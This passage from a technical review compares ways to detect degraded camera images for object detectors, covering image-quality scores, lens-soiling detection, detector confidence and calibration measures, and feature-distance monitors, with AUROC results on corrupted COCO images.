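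BRISQUE outperforms the feature distances partly because Mittal and colleagues developed it around JPEG and JPEG 2000 compression, white noise, Gaussian blur and transmission errors, and the COCO test includes distortions similar to several of these. The feature distances use only clean images. Still, BRISQUE takes little compute, so a more elaborate monitor is hard to justify for detecting mild degradation if it cannot beat this baseline.

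The weak results of the learned scores have no single obvious cause. Training on human ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because BRISQUE learned from ratings too and QualiCLIP did not. Some of MANIQA's weakness comes from its final scoring step. When Becker and colleagues ignored its score and measured how far its internal features lay from the average for clean images, its AUROC at severity 1 rose from 52.9% to 65.9%. The same change lowered CLIP-IQA's AUROC to 49.4% at severity 1 and 45.8% at severity 5, both below chance. Becker and colleagues suggest that CLIP's features mainly encode what a picture shows. If so, a heavily degraded picture could well lie closer to the average than a clean one, because it has less recognisable content.

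### Quality for people and quality for detectors

The AUROC figures measure whether a score reveals degradation. An engineer may also want to know whether the score tracks the harm to the detector, and there is good reason to doubt that a score designed for people does this. A colour cast can spoil a photograph for a viewer even though the detector can still find every car. A slight loss of detail can also make the detector miss a distant pedestrian when a viewer would hardly notice the change.

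Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, tested this on a large scale. They made 250 versions of each of 5,000 COCO photographs by applying ten types of degradation at five severities, sometimes evenly and sometimes with different strengths on the main objects and the background. They ran 20 detectors on every version and gave it an accuracy score based on how well the detectors' boxes matched the hand-drawn ones. Then they compared the ranking of the images by accuracy with their ranking by various quality scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

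MANIQA's rank correlation with detection accuracy was 0.38. DISTS, a measure designed for human judgement, reached only 0.41, even though it compares each image with the undistorted original. Wang and colleagues trained their own network to predict the effect of distortion on machines, and it reached 0.74.

The gap somewhat exaggerates the difference between human and machine quality. The new network was trained on the same ten degradations used in the test, though on different photographs, whereas MANIQA had been trained on human ratings. Four-fifths of the images also had uneven degradation, which is unusually hard to capture in one score for the whole image. On evenly degraded images, with a label that combined accuracy and the stability of the detectors' output, MANIQA's correlation was 0.54 and the new network's was 0.86. That difference is still large enough to support the objection.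 Wang and colleagues did not test BRISQUE, so its good AUROC on COCO does not show that it ranks images by detection accuracy.

Their examples show the mismatch in both directions. One picture, degraded at severity 3 throughout, scored only 0.32 on SSIM, a common measure of similarity to the original, but the models' score on it was almost intact at 0.98. In another, the main object was degraded at severity 5 and the background at severity 1. Its SSIM was 0.81, but the models' score was 0.05. Degrading the object usually hurts detection faster than degrading the background does, so an average over the whole picture can rank the two cases in the wrong order.

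Training on machine results also has limits. Wang and colleagues' network did best on pixelation and Gaussian noise, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.88, and worst on fog, with 0.66. It did worse on mild than on severe degradation, which is a drawback for a monitor meant to give early warning.

Findings also differ on whether one such score can serve many detectors. When Wang and colleagues split their detectors at random into groups of 16 and 4, the two groups ranked the images almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.96. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) reports the opposite for compression: different detectors lost accuracy on different images, so a metric trained for one generalised poorly to another. The set-ups explain much of the conflict. Wang and colleagues averaged over groups of general-purpose detectors and a wide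 range of degradations, which reduces the effect of any one model's peculiarities. The 2024 experiments used single detectors for everyday objects, faces and number plates. A system usually runs one detector, so a developer should check a general machine-quality score on that detector before relying on it.

### Quality relative to the training data

Kees and colleagues call an image good if its properties are common in the detector's training data, without relying on human opinion. They compute twelve simple measures, including brightness, contrast, sharpness, saturation and the share of overexposed pixels. A small network called a normalizing flow then learns how common each combination of values is among the training images of BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes. It gives each new image a log-likelihood, which is low when the combination is unusual, even if each value is common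 on its own.

The log-likelihood responded to all six simulated faults: darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a defective rolling shutter. The test used only five photographs, at ten strengths per fault, so it gives little information about error rates. With features from ResNet-18, an image classification network, in place of the twelve measures, the flow did not reliably detect any of the six faults.

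The same method gave low values to pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator, and to some photographs from a European driving dataset. The simulated pictures were not degraded, but their statistics differed from those of pictures from American dashboard cameras. Such a monitor may therefore raise alarms after a change of camera or country.

Kees and colleagues also ran a pedestrian detector with a confidence threshold of 0.7 and found that its precision was high on images with low likelihood, so high precision does not indicate that an image is good.

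### Dirt on the lens

A score for the whole image is a poor way to find dirt that hides only a small part of it. Carmakers are particularly interested in this problem because surround-view cameras are outside the car, while the front camera is behind the windscreen. *SoilingNet* (2019) gives three uses for a soiling detector: starting a cleaning system, lowering the confidence of the vision software or switching parts of it off, and helping software tailor image restoration to the type of dirt. The detector should preferably also locate the dirt, since the vision software may still work well in the clean parts of the image.

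*WoodScape* (2019), a dataset from surround-view cameras, distinguishes opaque soiling, typically mud and dust, from transparent soiling, typically water and ice, though water often produces opaque patches too. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each tile the dirt covers. With 16 equal tiles, a spot that covers 5% of the image can cover 80% of one tile, which makes it much harder to overlook.

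Coverage alone does not measure harm, because the same obstruction can affect one task much more than another. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) shows a large water drop through which the software still detects a bus but outlines the road surface very poorly. Whether that drop justifies an alarm depends on which of the two results the car needs.

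Glare and airborne dust, which feature in the Tesla investigation, can also degrade the view through a clean lens. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, so the newer cars rely on that function and have no radar to check the cameras against.

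## Alarms from the detector's own confidence and uncertainty

The image measures in the previous section do not use the detector's output. A detector already gives every box a confidence score, and if those scores fall when an image degrades, an engineer can build a monitor from them with almost no extra computation. Because each score describes a single box, the monitor has to combine them into one number for the whole image.

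### The uncertainty of one box

The simplest measure is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the box's confidence score. A box at 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.05.

*Class entropy* uses the probabilities of all the classes:

*H* = −Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*j*</sub>.

Suppose a detector distinguishes cars, trucks and background. A box with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39, and one with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.08. Entropy is also low where the network is confident that a patch is background. A patch with probabilities 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96 has an entropy of only 0.20, but its 1 − *p* is 0.98 because *p* is the highest probability among the object classes.

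Other measures concern the position of the box. A *probabilistic detector* outputs a Gaussian distribution for each of the four box coordinates, with a mean and a variance *σ*². In the simplest version, the four variances form the diagonal of a covariance matrix Σ, and the rest of the matrix is zero. Its size can be summarised by

- the trace, tr(Σ) = *σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + *σ*₃² + *σ*₄²
- the determinant, |Σ| = *σ*₁² *σ*₂² *σ*₃² *σ*₄²
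- the entropy, *H*(Σ) = 2 + 2 ln(2π) + ½ ln |Σ|

With standard deviations of 2, 2, 3 and 3 pixels, the trace is 26, the determinant 1,296 and the entropy 9.26. If the same car appears twice as wide and tall and the errors grow in proportion, the trace rises to 104, the determinant to 331,776 and the entropy to 12.03. All three measures therefore depend on the object's size, the determinant most of all. *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* (2023) corrects for this by dividing errors and uncertainties by the object's width and height before calibrating them.

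### From many boxes to one image

In the earlier example of a street with ten cars, degradation cut the number of reported boxes from ten to three, but the mean confidence of the reported boxes stayed at 0.77. Averaging only the three most certain boxes avoids this problem. The table compares the two averages with a plain sum.

| Image | Reported confidence scores | Sum of 1 − *p* | Mean of 1 − *p* | Mean over top three |
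|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear street, ten cars | 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, … 0.55 | 2.32 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| The same street, degraded | 0.86, 0.80, 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| The same street, dense fog | none | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Clear, empty road | none | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The sum falls as the detector detects fewer cars, so it ranks the images in the wrong order. The mean over the top three rises from 0.07 to 0.23.

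If the detector returns no boxes, there is no uncertainty to average, so the designer has to choose a value. Software that replaces the missing average with 0 gives the fogged street the lowest possible uncertainty. Oksuz and colleagues instead assign such images a very high value, typically 10¹², which guarantees rejection. This rule correctly rejects the fogged street, but it also rejects the empty road.

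Empty lists are rare if the monitor reads the candidates before the confidence threshold removes the weak ones, but the ambiguity remains. If the three strongest candidates score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 on the fogged street and 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 on the empty road, the monitor scores are 0.80 and 0.92, so the empty road looks worse. A clear road with one car can also score badly. Candidates at 0.95, 0.08 and 0.05 give 0.64 because two of the three cover background. Using only the most certain box would give 0.05, but then a single confident false box could make a ruined image look nominal.

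Oksuz and colleagues compared ways of combining box uncertainties into one score per image, based on how well each score separated images with known objects from images without any. For Faster R-CNN, the AUROC was 20.9% with the sum, 84.1% with the mean over all boxes, 94.1% with the three most certain boxes and 93.8% with the single most certain box. They attribute the poor results of the sum and the mean to the many noisy boxes that surround a few real objects. Using two, three or five boxes made little difference.

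### Where box uncertainties come from

Confidence and class entropy come with an ordinary detector. A variance for each coordinate requires extra outputs and a training objective that rewards honest variances, known as a *scoring rule*. The most common one is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for one coordinate is, up to a constant,

ln *σ* + (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²),

where *μ* is the predicted position and *y* the true one. If the prediction is 4 pixels off, a standard deviation of 4 costs 1.89. Claiming a standard deviation of 1 costs 8, and claiming 16 costs 2.80, so the rule punishes overconfidence much more than excessive caution.

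The *energy score* compares random draws *X* and *X*′ from the predicted distribution with the true box:

E‖*X* − *y*‖ − ½ E‖*X* − *X*′‖.

If the predicted distribution is far too narrow, this loss approaches the distance between the predicted and true boxes, whereas NLL grows without limit. If the distribution is far too wide, this loss grows in proportion to the width, whereas NLL grows only with the logarithm of the width. *Direct moment matching* trains the predicted variance to match the squared error.

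All three need a new training run but add little running time, because they need only one pass through the network per image. Their weakness is that the network learns its variances from the training images. If those are all sharp, the objective does not train the network to raise the variance when an image is blurred.

*Monte Carlo dropout* randomly switches off part of the network, runs the same image several times and measures how much the boxes vary. It works with a network that already contains dropout layers, but its running time grows with the number of passes. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) compares settings with 3 to 15 passes. Becker and colleagues timed one pass through YOLOv10 at 4.87 milliseconds. Ten full passes would take about 49 milliseconds, which lowers the maximum speed from about 205 images per second to about 20. Applying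 dropout only to the later layers is faster, since the backbone then runs once per image.

An *ensemble* trains several networks separately and compares their outputs. Five networks need five times the training, memory and computation of one. Both methods also need software to match boxes from different runs to the same object. If every run misses a car, there are no boxes from which to measure spread.

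### The self-aware detection task of 2023

Before 2023, researchers usually tested a detector's calibration, robustness and response to unfamiliar objects separately. Oksuz and colleagues combined them in one task. The detector must accept or reject each image and, if it accepts, output boxes with calibrated confidence scores.

They built one test for general objects and one for driving. In the general test, they trained detectors on COCO and tested them on 45,000 images from Objects365, a different collection with the same kinds of objects. They also made three corrupted copies of each image, at severities 1, 3 and 5, and added 110,000 out-of-distribution images with no object from the detector's classes, including photographs of house numbers and wildlife. The driving test used the same design, with nuImages for training and BDD100K for testing.

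A detector should accept the clean images and those at severities 1 and 3. At severity 5 it may reject an image without penalty, because there may be too little left to see. It should reject every out-of-distribution image.

The baseline detectors reject an image if the mean uncertainty of their top three boxes exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold requires examples of images to reject, which a normal validation set does not contain. Oksuz and colleagues made some, which they call *pseudo-OOD* images, by painting every labelled object in the validation images black. They then chose the threshold with the highest *balanced accuracy*, the harmonic mean of the share of original images accepted and the share of blacked-out images rejected. The harmonic mean is useful because it gives a monitor that rejects everything a score of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

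With this threshold, the Faster R-CNN version accepted 94.7% of the clean test images and rejected 81.6% of the out-of-distribution ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.7%. A simpler threshold, which accepts 95% of the validation images and needs no blacked-out copies, reached 83.2%.

These are good results for such a simple monitor, but the test suited it. Every image it had to accept contained at least one known object, and every image it had to reject contained none. The pseudo-OOD images also contain no known objects, so the procedure sets the threshold to reject images without them. For a car, that would include an empty road in perfect weather. AUROC was also lower when the unfamiliar images were ordinary scenes from Objects365 (83.7%) than when they were house numbers (99.8%).

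Still, average precision fell steadily as image-level uncertainty rose across clean and corrupted images. The group's explanation is that training exposes the classifier to up to about a thousand times more background regions than objects, which keeps its confidence low on unfamiliar input.

### Calibration and LaECE

For a calibrated image classifier, about 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. An early measure for detectors, the *detection expected calibration error* (D-ECE), compares confidence with precision, the fraction of detections that are correct. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) used D-ECE to show that calibration error is larger for boxes nearer the edges of the image.

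Precision does not distinguish a tight box from a loose one that just passes the IoU threshold. Oksuz and colleagues therefore introduced the *localisation-aware expected calibration error* (LaECE). For each class, it sorts the boxes into 25 equal ranges of confidence, or bins, and computes

LaECE<sub>*c*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*n*<sub>*j*</sub> / *n*) |*p̄*<sub>*j*</sub> − precision<sub>*j*</sub> × mean IoU<sub>*j*</sub>|,

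where *n*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number of boxes in bin *j*, *n* the number of boxes in the class, and *p̄*<sub>*j*</sub> the mean confidence in the bin. The mean IoU covers only the correct boxes. The final figure is the average over all classes.

Suppose a bin holds 10 of a detector's 40 car boxes, with a mean confidence of 0.80. Seven of the 10 match a car, and those seven have a mean IoU of 0.75. The calibrated confidence would be 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so the gap is 0.275 and the bin adds 0.25 × 0.275 = 0.069 to the error. D-ECE would compare 0.80 with 0.70 and find a gap of only 0.10. A drawback of the combined target is that a confidence of 0.5 can describe either boxes that match a car half the time and fit it perfectly when they do, or boxes that always match a car but have a mean IoU of 0.5.

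To calibrate a detector, the group fitted a function that converts its original confidence scores to better ones. The target for each validation box was its IoU if it matched an object and 0 if it did not. A straight-line fit reduced Faster R-CNN's LaECE from 43.3% to 17.7% on the general test. It slightly worsened that of ATSS, which was already fairly well calibrated, from 15.7% to 16.8%.

LaECE is easy to manipulate. Padding Faster R-CNN's output to 500 boxes per image with tiny, zero-confidence dummy boxes cut LaECE on COCO from 15.1% to 0.9%, while average precision stayed at 39.9. LaECE fell because the dummy boxes, though useless as detections, are perfectly calibrated. The task therefore requires detectors to discard low-confidence boxes before calibration.

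Post-processing can also change calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN was overconfident about giraffes and elephants after the usual post-processing, but not without it.

### The combined DAQ score

The task measures accuracy with the *localisation-recall-precision error* (LRP), which counts false boxes, missed objects and poor placement:

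LRP = [*N*<sub>FP</sub> + *N*<sub>FN</sub> + Σ (1 − IoU<sub>*i*</sub>)/(1 − *τ*)] / (*N*<sub>FP</sub> + *N*<sub>FN</sub> + *N*<sub>TP</sub>).

*N*<sub>FP</sub>, *N*<sub>FN</sub> and *N*<sub>TP</sub> are the numbers of false boxes, missed objects and correct boxes. The sum runs over the correct boxes, and *τ* is the minimum IoU for a match, here 0.10. With three correct boxes, each with an IoU of 0.80, one false box and one missed car, the error is (1 + 1 + 3 × 0.222)/5 = 0.53.

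The harmonic mean of 1 − LRP and 1 − LaECE gives a quality score for clean images and another for corrupted ones. *Detection Awareness Quality* (DAQ) is the harmonic mean of these two scores and the balanced accuracy. The best detector on the general test, Deformable DETR, had a balanced accuracy of 88.9%, a clean quality of 41.7% and a corrupted quality of 29.6%, so its DAQ was

3 / (1/0.889 + 1/0.417 + 1/0.296) = 43.5%.

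ATSS achieved the best result on the driving test, 44.7%. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that such detectors need extra care before anyone deploys them in safety-critical systems.

DAQ depends little on the monitor's accuracy, though. Even with a balanced accuracy of 100% on accept-or-reject decisions, Deformable DETR's DAQ would have risen only to 44.3%, because the low score comes almost entirely from the boxes. Similarly, the pseudo-OOD threshold improved Faster R-CNN's balanced accuracy by 4.5 points but its DAQ by only 0.6.

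### Later work on calibration and image scores

Researchers have since revised several parts of the 2023 design. *Beyond Classification* (2023) argues that training cannot directly minimise bin-based measures, including LaECE, because they are not both consistent and differentiable, and it derives an estimator that is both. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration* added a calibration term to the training objective and reduced calibration error on familiar images and under domain shift.

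Kuzucu and colleagues later questioned how researchers evaluate such training methods. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) summarises their objections to combining D-ECE with average precision, which makes results sensitive to thresholds, can evaluate different sets of boxes and neglects missed objects. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve to a finished detector's confidence scores. Under a stricter protocol, it beat Cal-DETR, which calibrates during training, by more than 7 points of D-ECE on COCO. The simple corrections of 2023 therefore still compare well with training methods, at least on familiar images.

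*Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) examined image-level scores for detectors such as DETR, which output a fixed number of predictions, most of which match no object. On images with higher average precision, the predictions that matched an object had higher mean confidence, and the rest had lower mean confidence. Averaging over all predictions mixes these opposite trends, which is another reason to use only a few boxes. The difference in mean confidence between the two groups could be a better monitor score, but a running system has to separate the groups without labels.

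### Results on degraded COCO images

The 2023 AUROC figures concern images without known objects. In the 2026 test, Becker and colleagues used the same kinds of score to separate clean COCO images from degraded ones that contain the same sorts of objects. They tested nine probabilistic detectors, which combine three designs (Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and DETR) with the three scoring rules, and aggregated every signal over three boxes. The table gives some of the AUROC figures in per cent, with ES standing for the energy score.

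| Signal | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (RetinaNet, NLL) | 52.9 | 56.9 | 61.5 | 69.7 | 77.7 |
| Class entropy (Faster R-CNN, ES) | 54.7 | 60.0 | 62.8 | 68.5 | 77.6 |
| Class entropy (RetinaNet, ES) | 52.2 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 51.9 |
| Box trace (RetinaNet, ES) | 52.6 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 60.3 | 65.4 |
| Box entropy (DETR, ES) | 49.9 | 55.7 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 63.1 |
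| Box determinant (DETR, ES) | 45.8 | 39.3 | 34.0 | 32.8 | 31.5 |

At severity 1, the best confidence signal is barely better than chance, and BRISQUE does better at every severity. With a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, the confidence signal misses 90% of degraded images at severity 1 and 53% at severity 5. Random alarms at the same false-alarm rate would miss 95%.

In the 2023 experiments, image degradation at severity 1 reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision on COCO from 39.9 to 31.3. It is fair to object to the test on the grounds that a mildly degraded image does not need an alarm if the detector still works, but this drop shows that even severity 1 can harm detection.

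In Becker and colleagues' results, class entropy beat raw confidence at severity 5 on all three versions of Faster R-CNN, by 77.6% to 73.2% in the energy-score version. These figures do not quite support their description of raw confidence as the strongest of these signals throughout.

On RetinaNet, class entropy stayed at chance under every scoring rule, likely because RetinaNet, unlike the other two designs, computes a separate yes-or-no probability for each class. These probabilities do not add up to 1, so there is more than one way to calculate an entropy from them. In the 2023 experiments, the choice of formula changed the AUROC of ATSS, which has the same kind of classifier, from 27.5% to 94.3%. RetinaNet's poor result may therefore reflect the formula more than the information in its output.

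The determinant for DETR fell as images got worse, so a monitor using it would flag the clean image more often than the degraded one. Reversing its sign would give 68.5% at severity 5, but a designer would need degraded images to know to reverse it, and on RetinaNet the determinant mostly rose as images got worse.

The entropy of the same DETR boxes reached 63.1%, compared with 31.5% for the determinant. This gap is surprising because a single box's entropy rises whenever its determinant does, so the two measures rank individual boxes identically. They can disagree only when averaged over several boxes. Three boxes with determinants of 1, 1 and 1,000 have a mean determinant of 334, while three with determinants of 50 have a mean of 50. Averaging the logarithms, as the entropy effectively does, gives 2.3 and 3.9, which reverses the order. In 2023, the two measures differed by at most 1.4 points.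 A gap of more than 30 points suggests that a few huge boxes or a software detail dominates the determinant, so the 31.5% is weak evidence about box uncertainty in general.

### When detections vanish

Becker and colleagues argue that such signals have a limit that better training cannot remove. A score computed from the detector's boxes requires boxes, and strong degradation removes them. If a fogged street and an empty road then produce identical outputs, any score computed from the output alone must be the same for both.

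A monitor that uses only the detector's confidence cannot tell a clear scene without objects from a degraded one if the detector's outputs are identical. How much this matters depends on how often the monitor encounters such clear scenes. A typical COCO image contains several objects, so a lack of confident boxes is a good sign of degradation, which is why confidence can work best there at severity 5, where the detector loses most. The 2023 test excluded clear scenes without known objects. Both tests therefore favour confidence signals, which would probably do worse on a quiet country road, where many clear scenes contain no objects.

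One approach is to treat every empty output as suspicious, as the 10¹² rule does. This works at a busy crossing, where an empty output is almost certainly wrong. On a road where 30% of frames really are empty, it produces a false alarm rate of at least 30%, even with a perfect detector. The rule also raises no alarm when the detector finds only three of ten cars.

Another reply is to recalibrate the confidence scores for degraded images. *Beyond Classification* notes that calibrating during training has handled domain shift better than correcting the scores afterward, though in image classification. But calibration concerns only the boxes a detector reports, so a detector can stay well calibrated while missing a large share of the objects in a scene. In the 2023 general test, the calibrated Faster R-CNN's LaECE barely changed, from 17.3% on clean images to 18.1% on corrupted ones, while the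 share of objects it missed rose from 52.3% to 72.4%. On the driving test, LaECE even improved, from 9.5% to 7.2%, while the share of missed objects rose from 58.1% to 74.7%. Some of these objects count as missed because the system rejected the whole image.

Checking consistency across frames is more promising, because it adds information that a single output lacks. A car that was 20 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago cannot have disappeared, so a sudden gap in its track is evidence of a miss. In 2020, D. Kang and colleagues proposed rules of this general kind, called *model assertions*. These rules need no labels and little computation, and can also catch errors on sharp images.

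Their success depends on how misses are distributed over time. If a detector misses a car in half of all frames, independently each time, the chance of missing it in ten frames in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the flickering box is easy to notice. But fog barely changes from one frame to the next, so a pedestrian who first comes into range inside a fog bank may never get a box, and then there is no track to interrupt. A frozen video feed also passes the check, because its boxes are identical in every frame. Becker and colleagues score each image separately and regard video as a complement that needs separate testing on sequences.

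## Comparing internal features with those of clean images

The backbone computes feature maps for every image, so a monitor that uses them still has a signal when the detector finds nothing. The maps also depend on the particular network, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that failures are hard to anticipate without inspecting the network.

Most monitors of this type are built the same way. An engineer runs a trained detector, with its weights frozen, on a large set of clean training images and condenses each image's feature maps into a vector or a set of statistics. A mathematical description of these clean results serves as the reference, and a new image's score is its distance from that reference. This method requires no degraded images and no record of the detector's errors. Becker and colleagues included several such monitors in their 2026 comparison on COCO. Zimmermann, Holzbach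 and Lerch (2026) describe fitting three of them to YOLOv8, an older YOLO model, in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*.

### What pooling throws away

Each feature map has many channels, one for each learned filter. The version of YOLOv8 that Zimmermann and colleagues used predicts boxes from three feature maps, with 256 channels on an 80-by-80 grid, 512 on a 40-by-40 grid and 512 on a 20-by-20 grid. Together, these maps contain about 2.7 million numbers per image. *Global average pooling* replaces each channel's grid with its mean, which leaves 1,280 numbers.

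A channel's mean doesn't show how its response is distributed. In the earlier example of a car's edge, blur turned one response of 100 into five responses of 20. The total is still 100, so the channel's mean doesn't change. Later layers react differently to weak, wide edges, so blur does change their means somewhat. Taking the maximum as well would help, since it falls from 100 to 20. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, use both mean and maximum pooling on three levels of a detector.

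Pooling also discards position. If a channel's response is uniform across the grid and dirt reduces it to zero over 5% of the cells, the mean drops by only 5%, whether the dirt covers sky or a pedestrian.

### Distances in a two-channel example

Suppose pooling leaves two numbers, one for coarse edges and one for fine texture. Over the clean images, both have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, because a busy scene raises both. Image A is sharp and very busy, at (7, 7). Image B is slightly blurred, at (6, 4), and image C has lost half its contrast, at (2.5, 2.5). The straight-line distance from the mean is 2.83 for A and 1.41 for B, so by this measure the sharp image is worse than the blurred one.

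The *pristine prototype* monitor uses the direction of the vector and ignores its length. If *z* is the new image's vector and *μ* the average of the clean vectors, its score is the cosine distance

*S* = 1 − (*z* · *μ*) / (‖*z*‖ ‖*μ*‖).

A points in the same direction as the mean, so it scores 0, while B scores 0.019. C also scores 0, because halving both numbers doesn't change the direction.

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of how the clean vectors vary:

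*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − *μ*),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean vectors. For two channels with unit variance and correlation *ρ*, and deviations *a* and *b* from the mean, this becomes

*D*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*ρab*) / (1 − *ρ*²).

For A, the squared distance is (4 + 4 − 7.2)/0.19 = 4.2, so *D* = 2.05. For B, it is (1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 20, so *D* = 4.47. B now scores more than twice as high as A because coarse edges and fine texture rarely move in opposite directions in clean images.

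*ViM* (virtual-logit matching) uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which clean vectors vary most. It then measures only what lies outside them:

*r* = ‖(*I* − *PP*<sup>T</sup>)(*z* − *μ*)‖,

where the columns of *P* are the main directions and *I* is the identity matrix. Zimmermann and colleagues keep 100 directions at each of the three levels. The original method for classifiers combines *r* with the class outputs, but a detector has no single set of class outputs for a whole image, so they use *r* alone. In the example, the main direction is the diagonal along which both channels rise together.

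| Image | Straight line | Cosine | Mahalanobis | ViM residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sharp and busy (7, 7) | 2.83 | 0 | 2.05 | 0 |
| B, slightly blurred (6, 4) | 1.41 | 0.019 | 4.47 | 1.41 |
| C, half the contrast (2.5, 2.5) | 3.54 | 0 | 2.56 | 0 |

The methods that ignore scene A's busyness also give C a low score, because a loss of contrast shifts the features along the same diagonal as a change of scene. With only clean images, a monitor cannot distinguish the two causes. Real networks have hundreds of channels, and contrast loss will rarely scale them all equally, so the failure is less complete in practice.

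A *nearest-neighbour* monitor stores the clean vectors and measures the distance from a new image's vector to the closest ones. Zimmermann and colleagues scale the vectors to equal length and use the distance to the fifth-nearest. Unlike distance to the mean, this can detect an image that lies near the mean but far from every clean image. For example, if clean city scenes cluster around 2 on some channel and motorway scenes around 8, an image at 5 lies on the mean but about 3 away from every clean image. The drawback is that storing 1,280 numbers for each of 60,000 images takes about 300 megabytes at 32-bit precision, and the monitor has to search them for each new frame.

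### Gram matrices and activation histograms

Two other methods describe the responses before averaging removes their spread. A *Gram matrix* records how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places. For channels *i* and *j*, with responses *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*c*) and *F*<sub>*j*</sub>(*c*) in cell *c*, its entry of order *p* is

*G*<sub>*ij*</sub> = (Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*c*)<sup>*p*</sup> *F*<sub>*j*</sub>(*c*)<sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

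Higher orders give more weight to strong responses. Zimmermann and colleagues use orders 1 to 5, record the smallest and largest values in the training images, and treat values outside those limits as a warning. For the car's edge, the order-1 entry for a channel paired with itself is 100² = 10,000 when the image is sharp and 5 × 20² = 2,000 when it is blurred. If the clean images ranged from 4,000 to 15,000, the blurred value would be half the lower limit. The limits depend on the most extreme training images, so a single badly exposed photograph in the training set can widen them and hide later faults.

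*HACT* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) developed *activation histograms* for image classifiers. A network layer multiplies its inputs *x*<sub>*j*</sub> by weights *W*<sub>*ij*</sub> and adds up the products. Before the addition, the method takes the absolute value of each product, *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> = |*W*<sub>*ij*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub>|, and counts what share of these values falls into each range. The score is the *Wasserstein distance* between the image's histogram and the average histogram of clean images, which is the smallest total of share times distance moved that turns one histogram into the other. For example, if the clean histogram has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in bins centred on 1, 2 and 3, and a new image has 0.7, 0.3 and 0, then a share of 0.2 has to move two units, and the distance is 0.4.

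On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this method caught 95% of images from other collections with a false alarm rate of 0.03%, compared with 20.7% for the next best method. The margin depends on a cut-off that excludes products near zero. Setting the cut-off to zero in the convolutional layer raised the false alarm rate to 23.3%. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi chose the cut-off using the same collections they tested on. They tested the method on images with new content, but not on blurred or noisy images. The method isn't especially fast, taking 90 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50 even after they skipped most of the channels.

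The original compares each image with the average histogram of its predicted class. A street scene has no single class, so a detector needs a different reference. Becker and colleagues take the histogram monitor for their COCO comparison from *Operational Readiness for Object Detection*, a 2026 conference paper by most of the same group.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow, the type of network that Kees and colleagues fitted to simple image measures, can also learn the density of pooled features. It transforms a vector *z* step by step into *u* = *f*(*z*), and training makes the transformed clean vectors follow a standard bell curve in every dimension. Each step is reversible, so the density of the original vector follows exactly:

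log *p*(*z*) = log *N*(*f*(*z*)) + log |det(∂*f*/∂*z*)|.

*N* is the bell-curve density, and the second term corrects for how much *f* stretches or compresses the space around *z*. The monitor score is −log *p*(*z*). Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, a flow can represent curved or separate clusters of clean images.

Becker and colleagues tried both a single flow for the features of several layers together and a separate flow for each layer. These flows used averaged features from a ResNet, whereas the other monitors used YOLOv10, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the flow.

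### Results on degraded COCO images

The table gives AUROC in per cent from the 2026 comparison. The last two columns give miss rates at severities 1 and 5, with a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images. At that threshold, random alarms would miss 95% of the corrupted images.

| Monitor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Missed at 1 | Missed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation histograms | 64.4 | 72.6 | 77.8 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 40.2 |
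| Gram matrices | 63.9 | 71.9 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 45.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.9 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 76.3 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 66.4 |
| ViM | 63.3 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 65.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.9 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 79.9 | 57.3 |
| Prototype, six layers | 63.6 | 68.2 | 74.9 | 77.8 | 80.4 | – | – |
| Prototype, last layer | 53.8 | 55.0 | 57.4 | 62.7 | 64.8 | – | – |
| Flow, early layers | 49.7 | 50.1 | 55.1 | 64.4 | 73.6 | 90.1 | 59.8 |
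| Flow, late layers | 49.6 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 56.2 | 61.5 | 96.7 | 87.4 |

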